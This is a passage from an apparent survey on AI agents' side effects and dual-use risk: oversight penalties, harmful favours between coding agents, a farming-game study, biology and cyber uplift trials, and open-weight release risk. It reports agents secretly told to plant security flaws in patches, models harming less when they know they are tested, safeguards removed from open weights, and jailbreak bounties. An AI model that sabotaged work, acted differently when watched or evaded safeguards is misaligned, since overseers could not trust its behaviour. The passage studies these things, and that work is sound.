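*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which may be smaller language models. An agent proposes several actions, which must include a safe fallback such as doing nothing, and rates how useful each would be. Each overseer scores every action, and the penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and the fallback's. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

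Designers of the earlier agents had to guess λ, but here the system adjusts it after every action:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α),

where the loss runs from 0 for no harm to 1, α is the rate of harm the owner will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one.

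Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and L is a level of λ at which the system always chooses the fallback. Harm pushes λ up, and once λ reaches L no further harm can happen until it falls again, so losses can exceed the target only by a fixed total. The proof assumes nothing about what situations the agent meets, even if an adversary picks them. It does assume that the fallback is harmless, that the system observes every loss, and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback.

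The bound can be loose at first. If L were 0.8, λ₀ were 0 and η were 0.1, the guarantee for a 5% target would allow 14% after 100 actions and 5.9% after 1,000. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI collection, the system did better than the bound. An unrestrained agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a 10% target, the rate was 10.9%. The average game reward fell from 54 to 49, well within the variation between runs. A language model judged the violations.

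Meeting the target sacrificed more useful work when the agents repaired software. An agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real bugs, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Choosing that patch every time fixed 29% of the bugs but let flaws through in 55% of cases. With a target of 5%, flaws got through in 5.0% of cases and the patches fixed 14.3% of the bugs, hardly more than the 12% fixed by the fallback, a minimal patch. This experiment concerns planted sabotage more than side effects, but it shows how much useful work a strict target can prevent. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling an average rate is a poor defence against very rare catastrophes, such as a bank losing its records.

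The harmless fallback is also a strong assumption, since stopping halfway through a database update may do more damage than finishing it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) makes a theoretical proposal to use a different fallback for each kind of action. An agent could save a draft instead of sending an email, or log a proposed deletion instead of carrying it out. Chen's contract fixes these fallbacks in advance so that an operator can't later pick a risky one to make the agent's action look safe by comparison.

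### Favours that harm a third party

A company can also limit what each agent has permission to change, but agents may do damage within their permissions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had pairs of agents work on separate tasks in shared code. One agent needed a change to a file that the other owned, and the rules required such requests to go to a reviewer. After two practice tasks, the reviewer was unavailable for the remaining ten. The file's owner could still make the change for the other agent, though the researchers had not told it to help and it gained nothing by helping.

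Across four models, 58.8% of runs included at least one favour. Some tasks contained a trap, where the obvious change would break an absent team's service. On those tasks, 43.7% of favours did this damage, although there was a safe way to make every change. After practice on harmless tasks, Gemini-3.7-Flash caused damage in 75% of its favours on trap tasks, while Claude-Sonnet-5.5 caused none.

The researchers then tested several remedies with one model, GPT-6-Luna, using 200 trap tasks for each remedy. The last two columns of the table show figures calculated by multiplying the results.

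| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks with a harmless favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 43% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 54% |
| Report of errors and edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 61% |
| Report of the exact code at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 69% |

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made help safer partly by reducing it. The agents did fewer favours overall, but harmless favours became more common, so the agents seem to have switched to safer changes as well as helping less. Reporting the exact code at fault prevented about as much harm as the penalty and left the agents more willing to help. Both remedies work only if somebody detects the damage, which in practice means the absent team must have written tests for its service.

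In another set of runs, telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer cut favours from 86% of tasks to 61%. Favours did not fall further because owners saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. The share of harmful favours hardly changed. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours, but agents that needed help could then hardly ever finish their tasks.

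### Harm in plain view

In that experiment, the agents may not have known that a change would break something. Brazilek and colleagues removed this uncertainty with a farming game in which nine language models each ran two tractors that collected corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model was told what it was and could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel. All the models avoided nearly every rock when hitting one would have lost them 10 units, so they understood the choice.

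When the briefing said that the game would also score the crew's morality, without defining it, the models drove over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they met. The researchers could compare six models with step-by-step reasoning after removing the morality score. Five of the six had driven over fewer than 6% of animals with the score, but all six drove over more than 84% without it. DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned that the briefing mentioned no penalty and "there's no downside to driving over the pig". This is very close to what the 2016 argument about the vase predicts, even though a language model, unlike the simple robot, was trained on a lot of text about how people feel about pigs.

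The moral instruction was also easily weakened. Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over about 4% of animals, but 39% when the briefing included four points about how to drive a tractor. The four points never mentioned animals, and filler text of the same length had no such effect. Some models also drove over more animals when swerving used more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8.

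On the legal scale of intent, running over an animal that the game has just named is closer to a known side effect than to an accident. These models already had a perfect forecast of the consequences, so better prediction would not have helped them.

### Teaching agents what their tools do

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tried to train small open models to be cautious. They built a simulated office in which every tool is labeled by its effect: computing something, reading data, making a change that the user can correct later, or doing something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program replays the agent's actions to check that it got the user's confirmation before doing anything irreversible, didn't repeat an action when that would duplicate its effect, and read data before changing it.

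The rule on repetition addresses a common fault. Kovalenko and Redchych cite research in which leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes when the first attempt's result was still pending or the request had arrived twice. In a payment system, an agent that did this could pay a bill twice.

Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it took none, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%. The researchers then tested it in an online shop with tools it had never seen. It completed more tasks there than the untrained model, but took 24 to 37 unconfirmed irreversible actions in 547 tasks, depending on the training data, compared with 7 for the untrained model. In 28 tasks that involved buying an item, it paid without asking in 13 to 19.

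Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to ask before using particular tools instead of before doing anything irreversible. With the effect labels shown and some tools renamed during training, it took 19 unconfirmed actions instead of 24, a difference that could be chance. A company that tested the agent only in the office would have thought the problem was solved, so a test of this kind needs to include tools that were absent from training.

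### Repairing the damage

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study what an agent should do when efforts to prevent harm have failed. Each of the 50 tasks in their test, BackBench, starts on a computer where an agent has already done harm. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public channel. It has to delete the message, check who still has access, send the file to the right people and tell them what happened.

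The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons of written recovery plans and trained a small model to predict which plan people would prefer. An agent that wrote ten plans and followed the one this model rated highest did better than the same agent without help, and the researchers estimate that people would prefer its recovery 67% of the time. People generally favoured quick, targeted repairs over thorough ones. But two people judging the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15), which makes human preference an unreliable target. For example, a bank's customers might want a failed server back within minutes, while its auditors might first want to know why it failed.

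In their work on recovery, Li and colleagues assume that something has already detected the harm, and they acknowledge that some damage is irreversible. For example, deleting a message that reveals salaries doesn't help if a colleague has already read it. A repair can also have side effects, such as when restoring a server from yesterday's backup erases the records of today's payments.

### What simulated tests leave out

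These rates are better suited to comparing models or remedies under the same conditions. None of them estimates how often agents do harm at work. Choudhury and colleagues put a trap in every task when they compared remedies, and Overman and Bayati ordered sabotage in about half of their tasks.

Test designers also decide in advance what counts as damage. Choudhury and colleagues could detect a broken service because they had written a check for it. But nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, which was the original difficulty with side effects, so an agent that passes every check may still damage something that nobody thought to check. The farming game also makes harm easier to notice, because it points out each animal. Brazilek and colleagues compared it with a travel-booking test in which nothing draws attention to the harm. Of the four models in both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash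 did best on the travel test and worst on the farming game, so noticing a harm and giving something up to avoid it seem to be separate abilities.

Agents may behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of driving over animals fell from 19% to 10% when the farm briefing described the task as an evaluation, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate hardly changed. Real incidents with agents are therefore an important check on these results.

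The simulated people are also unrealistic. The user in the simulated office is a script that confirms whatever irreversible action the agent proposes, and the reviewer of shared code never approves a harmful change. A real user who is tired of approval requests may confirm a disastrous one without reading it.

Side effects and overreliance are usually easy to tell apart. The bank's server crashed because of what the agent did, while the firm with the clean report lost out because its engineers skipped their own checks. The two overlap when a rule makes an agent ask before every irreversible step. A person then decides whether to allow a possible side effect, so how well the rule protects the bank depends on how carefully that person reads the question.

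Malicious use differs more, because the harm is part of the task. An agent that carries out a criminal's order perfectly may have no side effects. A penalty on lost options would do little against a thief who copies a hospital's patient records, since the hospital can still do everything it could do before. Deleting the backups would incur a large penalty, but a criminal who controls the agent's settings can remove it by setting λ to zero. The thief may also benefit from research on side effects, because an agent that never crashes a server is harder to notice. Testing how an agent responds to harmful orders therefore requires separate benchmarks, such as AgentHarm, which Kovalenko and Redchych describe as a measure of how readily agents complete explicitly harmful tasks.

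## Tests of how much AI helps with harmful tasks

An agent that obeys a harmful order may still be unable to carry it out. To judge a dual-use capability, researchers also need to test whether a model can do the harmful task or help someone who would otherwise fail at it. They often switch off safeguards for these tests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

### Exams, solo tasks and trials

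The cheapest kind of test to run is an exam. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes two biology exams. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs. Anyone can repeat an exam on a new model within hours, but the results can't show whether a beginner would know what to ask the model or could act on its answer.

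In a second kind of test, the model gets a goal and some tools and works alone. For hacking, testers used to rely on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, moved away from these puzzles because they were too simple and rarely included anyone watching for intruders (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers.

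Developers also hire specialists to act as attackers, and some run uplift trials, which compare people who have AI with people who don't. The results of both depend heavily on who takes part and how long they get. Zhang looked at how twelve developers' safety policies describe the attackers they worry about. Magic, an AI company, describes someone with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Other policies refer only to "terrorists" or "low-skilled" actors, and some don't describe an attacker. Two companies could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one had a lone beginner in mind and the other a government laboratory.

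The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds in 3% of attempts and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 14% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 95%. A patient attacker might well make a hundred attempts, though on a monitored network the first few failures could expose them.

### Calculating uplift

Uplift is the difference between the success rates of two comparable groups:

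U = (success rate with AI) − (success rate without AI).

Suppose 200 volunteers with no security experience get a week to find a serious flaw in a practice program. The researchers randomly pick 100 to use the flaw-finder, and the other 100 use whatever they can find on the internet. If 30 people succeed with the tool and 20 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, and the tool made success 1.5 times as likely. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited the tool with all 30 successes, although about 20 of those people would probably have succeeded anyway.

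Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. The usual 95% range for the example runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the tool might have no effect or more than double the success rate. With 800 volunteers and the same success rates, the range would shrink to between 4 and 16 points.

For rare outcomes, the ratio of two success rates and the difference between them can give very different impressions. A tool that raises the success rate from one person in 1,000 to two doubles it but adds only 0.1 percentage points.

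### Biology on a screen and at the bench

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker result than finding that the models would help. Two uplift studies published in February 2026 were designed to measure the help directly, and their results were very different.

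*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems that could be done entirely on a computer. The problems came from eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while the 47 with technical training mostly did one task each, either with or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Almost 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

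Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which weakens the comparison. Most people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so those without AI may not have searched as hard as a determined attacker would.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory with or without AI, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

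| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |
| Kept cells growing successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5 points |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points |

The first row shows the main result, which the researchers had chosen in advance, and it depends on just nine people, four with AI and five without. The trial was too small for such a hard task. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI makes no difference.

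Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think the AI was less helpful, while those without it grew surer that it would have helped them.

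Participants in both studies used much the same models from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain why one study found a fourfold gain and the other hardly any. The more likely explanation is that laboratory work takes skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples free of contamination or noticing when cells look unhealthy. The exams didn't measure these skills. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best model on the Virology Capabilities Test had already outscored 94% of expert virologists.

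People also did not use the models as well as they could have. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, much as GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so just using the models more does not seem to have been enough.

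Neither study provides much evidence about the danger today. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the tasks. But their trial ended in August 2025, and the models and people's skill in using them have improved since. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Breaking into a hardened network

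A model can carry out a whole hacking attack on a computer, so testers can run it without a human. AISI's earlier ranges, the simulated networks it uses for these tests, were small and had no defences, and the model started with some access to the network. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, by AISI's count.

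AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that defenders recommend, and nobody deliberately added a way in. The testers told the model only its goal, which was to take administrative control of the research section.

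*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had not seen models do original research in its ranges before. These models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

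The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably high. If that rate were 78%, the model would have had only about a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show little about how often the model would succeed against others.

AISI noted several conditions that made the attack easier than it would be in many companies (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The range ran automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or defensive AI responded to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a setup error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. A security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical intrusion, but nobody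 has tested whether it would have.

AISI expects that the results could also improve with better supporting software, a bigger budget or a skilled person steering the agent. Zero Energy tests what a model can do alone, and AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. The uplift for a beginner could still be very large if the safeguards failed, because a beginner would have almost no chance against such a network unaided, and an agent that needs only a goal gives its user few chances to hinder it.

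AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its top level for hacking ability. OpenAI reserves this rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to the second description, except that it has no defenders.

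OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench. A perfect score may mean only that the test was too easy, and it leaves no way to measure further progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used attacks on real software and hardware instead. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular graded easy, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any at the top grade, Elite.

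### A finding that is both attack and repair

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers, some of them at Leiden University, meant it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. It was a candidate in a US government competition for new standards and had survived two years of expert review.

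Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional guidance, mostly on organising the project. The model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find the symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had claimed, which removed much of its appeal.

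Anthropic told the designers in June 2026 and published the attack on July 28, to coincide with its disclosure on the competition's public mailing list.

The method that would help a forger also gives the designers and the competition's judges a reason to strengthen or reject HAWK, so Anthropic could not have produced the benefit without the risk. The outcome was good largely because nobody relied on HAWK yet and its designers learned of the method before the public did. If banks had already adopted the smallest version, the discovery would have exposed them until they could replace it, and publishing the details would have been much harder to justify.

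### Abilities that a weak test misses

Anthropic's other project shows how easily a tester can underestimate a model by stopping too early. A researcher asked Mythos Preview for a better attack on a weakened form of AES, one of the most widely used encryption methods. In its first runs, the model gave up and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting, and later sent a few more messages insisting on original research. The model then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though it is still far from practical and does not break full AES.

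Evaluators call this effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and computing budgets are part of it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. The estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A tester who applied the earlier limit to that run would have stopped it about 3% of the way through and recorded a failure.

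A low score on these tests is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. David Krueger, who objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues say that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even thorough testers could miss a dangerous ability.

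Krueger's claim seems right if "safe" means "certainly safe". But if a model fails a task even after testers try hard to get it to succeed, that is still evidence that it can't do the task, and the evidence is stronger the more the testers resemble a capable attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy suggest that it is a much weaker hacker than its successors, though it might have succeeded with a skilled human guiding it.

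### From a score to actual harm

A capability score doesn't measure anyone's intentions. GPT-6.2 Astra would have the same record on Zero Energy whether its next user was a burglar or a bank testing its own defences.

To estimate the extra attacks that a tool causes, one would need the number of people who try as well as their success rate. If n₀ people try without AI and succeed at rate p₀, and n₁ people try with it and succeed at rate p₁, then

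extra successful attacks = n₁·p₁ − n₀·p₀.

If 50 people attempt an attack with or without the flaw-finder, the invented success rates of 20% and 30% mean that it raises the number of successful attacks from 10 to 15. If another 50 people also try because the method is easier, the number rises to 30. An uplift trial estimates only the two success rates, and it measures them in volunteers, who may differ a good deal from criminals.

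The net effect also depends on how many attacks the tool prevents. If companies used the flaw-finder to close holes that would have led to 25 break-ins, it would prevent more break-ins than it enabled, even under the more pessimistic total. None of these tests measures prevented attacks, and estimating the marginal risk of a release would also require records of how often people attempt attacks with the tools they already have.

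### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. In the study of threat actors, Zhang adds that defenders can't fully trust today's AI tools, so they hesitate to use them in the systems most likely to be attacked. An attacker can tolerate a clumsy tool, because if it crashes a hospital's booking system, it's the hospital that suffers. That risk gives the hospital a good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

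Defenders can search their own code and settings openly, with full access, before an attacker sees them. AISI's staff spent two weeks using leading models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of their research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Once a software company repairs a flaw and its customers install the repair, no attacker can use that flaw against them. Defenders could therefore gain an advantage over time if they repair flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

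Cheap searches for security weaknesses help both attackers and defenders, though only defenders also have to pay for repairs. At $168 a run, a company could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack its network every month for about $2,000 a year, and a criminal with access to the same model without safeguards could try a dozen companies for the same money. Other models cost far less. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token range test cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model is not necessarily as good an attacker.

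Defenders may be weakest at repairing flaws. Anthropic reports that models now find so many bugs that the people who confirm and fix them struggle to keep up. Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws a week and a new tool reports 50. After ten weeks, 400 flaws are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 weeks if the team works in order, while an attacker with the same tool needs only one of them. The team could fix the most dangerous flaws first, or use AI to write repairs, but someone still has to check the work, which can be slow. Mythos Preview took a week to find its improved attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct.

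Some repairs reach everyone much faster than others. Nobody was using HAWK, so its designers had nothing to repair on other people's computers. A company that runs its own website can change the code the same day, but a hospital may have equipment whose maker no longer issues updates. Repairs are slower still in biology, where a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and given to people one at a time. The same gain in AI ability could therefore favour defenders of new software, which they can check before release, but favour attackers of old machines that nobody maintains.

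## How dual-use risk differs between public and restricted systems

Whether a dual-use model helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on who can use it. The flaw-finding model would find the same flaws whether its maker kept it in-house, rented it to ten banks or let anyone download it, but different people would be using it. The choice also affects what the maker can do if it later learns that the model is more dangerous than it thought.

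### From internal use to downloadable weights

Zhang describes access to AI models as a range, from systems that only a company's own staff can use to weights that anyone can download, instead of using the common labels "open" and "closed".

| Access | Who can use the system | Can the owner log its use? | Can users remove the safeguards? | Can the owner undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The owner's staff | Yes, but outsiders can't check the logs | Some staff can | There is nothing to undo, unless someone steals the weights |
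| Approved users | People and organisations that the owner has checked | Yes | No, but the owner may lift some for them | Yes |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Yes | No, but some users find ways around them | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | No | Yes | No |

The biggest change is in the last row. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that people who run their own copy of a model can avoid the owner's filters and remove the safeguards inside the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid a large open model's safety training for less than $200 in computing.

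Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

A website that hosts an open model can take it down, which deters casual users. Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. The owner of a hosted service can cut everyone off at once, but can't take back what users already have. If the flaw-finder had already written code for the hospital break-in, the criminal would still have that code after the owner closed the account.

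An internal system can also end up in the last row without anyone deciding to release it. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, though as of December 2025 they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights.

### Marginal risk in numbers

To estimate marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the existing danger, one can multiply four numbers for each way of releasing the model:

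extra successful attacks a year = users × share who are malicious × share of those who are not stopped × added chance of success.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Monitored service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Share who are malicious | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Malicious users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of malicious users not stopped | 5% | 60% |
| Added chance of success | 10 points | 10 points |
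| Extra successful attacks a year | 5 | 60 |

The open model has fewer users because it needs expensive computers, but a larger share of its users are malicious because nobody monitors its use. The example assumes that 40% of the malicious users fail to get the open model running or to remove its safeguards, and some would certainly fail. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that running and altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from these models to come mostly from well-resourced attackers.

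In this example, keeping the weights private prevents 55 attacks a year. That figure depends heavily on the service's safeguards. If 60% of malicious users got past them, the two releases would be equally dangerous. If 90% did, the service would lead to 90 attacks a year, more than the open weights would, because a website is easier to use. A failure rate that high is possible, since almost nine in ten novices in the computer-based biology study reported little trouble getting sensitive information from hosted models.

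The benefit of keeping the weights private also shrinks if another developer releases an equally capable open model. From then on, the criminals whom the service turned away can use the other model instead, so

attacks prevented = 55 × (months until an equal open model appears) / 12.

A year's delay prevents 55 attacks, six months about 28 and three months about 14. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the ability.

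This formula probably undervalues delay, because defenders can use the extra months to repair their systems. Suppose their repairs reduce the added chance of success from 10 percentage points to 4 before the equally capable open model appears. That model would then lead to 24 attacks a year instead of 60, so the delay would still prevent 36 attacks a year after it ended. If nobody made repairs, the delay would only postpone the damage.

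Judging each release by its marginal risk can also hide a large total risk. Suppose five developers each release an open model that adds 2 percentage points to an attack's chance of success. If there are 600 malicious users and nothing stops them, each release adds 12 successful attacks a year. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases add 60. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect and say that estimating how a release will change risk is complex and depends on the context.

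### Worst-case tests before an open release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. Users could remove the safeguards, so before the release OpenAI altered its own copies to make them more harmful and tested those. This kind of test is much more informative about an open model than counting how often the original refuses harmful requests.

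Bengio and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, the altered versions did not reach the company's "high" capability threshold. Zhang, however, reports from the same research that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in risky areas of biology. The best models scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

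Both accounts can be true because they use different standards. A threshold depends on what the model can do, whatever else is available, while marginal risk depends on how much risk the model adds beyond that of other models. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had scored about as well on the biology test, so OpenAI's release seems to have added little to what that test measures. But OpenAI had to use the test to predict the worst anyone would ever do with the weights, including people using methods invented years later. Casper and colleagues report that people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI can't recall any of those copies.

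After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it was able to return to an earlier version. Nobody had attacked GPT-4o, so the ability to withdraw a model is also useful against unintended harm.

Developers can make an open model safer for longer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues report that models trained this way can resist harmful alteration ten times as effectively as models with defences added after training. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field, such as the parts of biology most relevant to weapons. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. They consider it an open question whether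 filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

### One model with two kinds of access

Anthropic began by restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to its Project Glasswing partners in April 2026. This gave the partners time to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

The size of that head start is uncertain. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. It was less clear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. If the gain was mainly in exploitation, restricting access made more sense, because an attacker needs a working exploit while a defender can often repair a flaw without one. But *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*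 (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with comparable abilities, in the same month as Mythos. The head start from Anthropic's restriction was therefore probably much shorter than seven months. However, GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could still filter requests and ban accounts.

In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a filter detects such a request, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic offered it first to its Glasswing partners. The company also planned to let selected biologists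 use a version without the biology and chemistry filters.

Restricting access to an AI system treats dual use as a question of who is asking. A bank's security team and a burglar might send the same request, and no filter can reliably tell them apart from the words alone. Checking customers in advance gives the system's owner other evidence about their intentions.

Anthropic offered a reward to outsiders who could defeat the filters. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people who use them. To help catch them, it keeps business customers' data from these models for 30 days.

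Anthropic says the filters also sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Malicious users are rare, so most of the people affected are probably innocent. Biologists are affected most, because the weaker model answers most requests about biology and chemistry, including those from people working on new medicines.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

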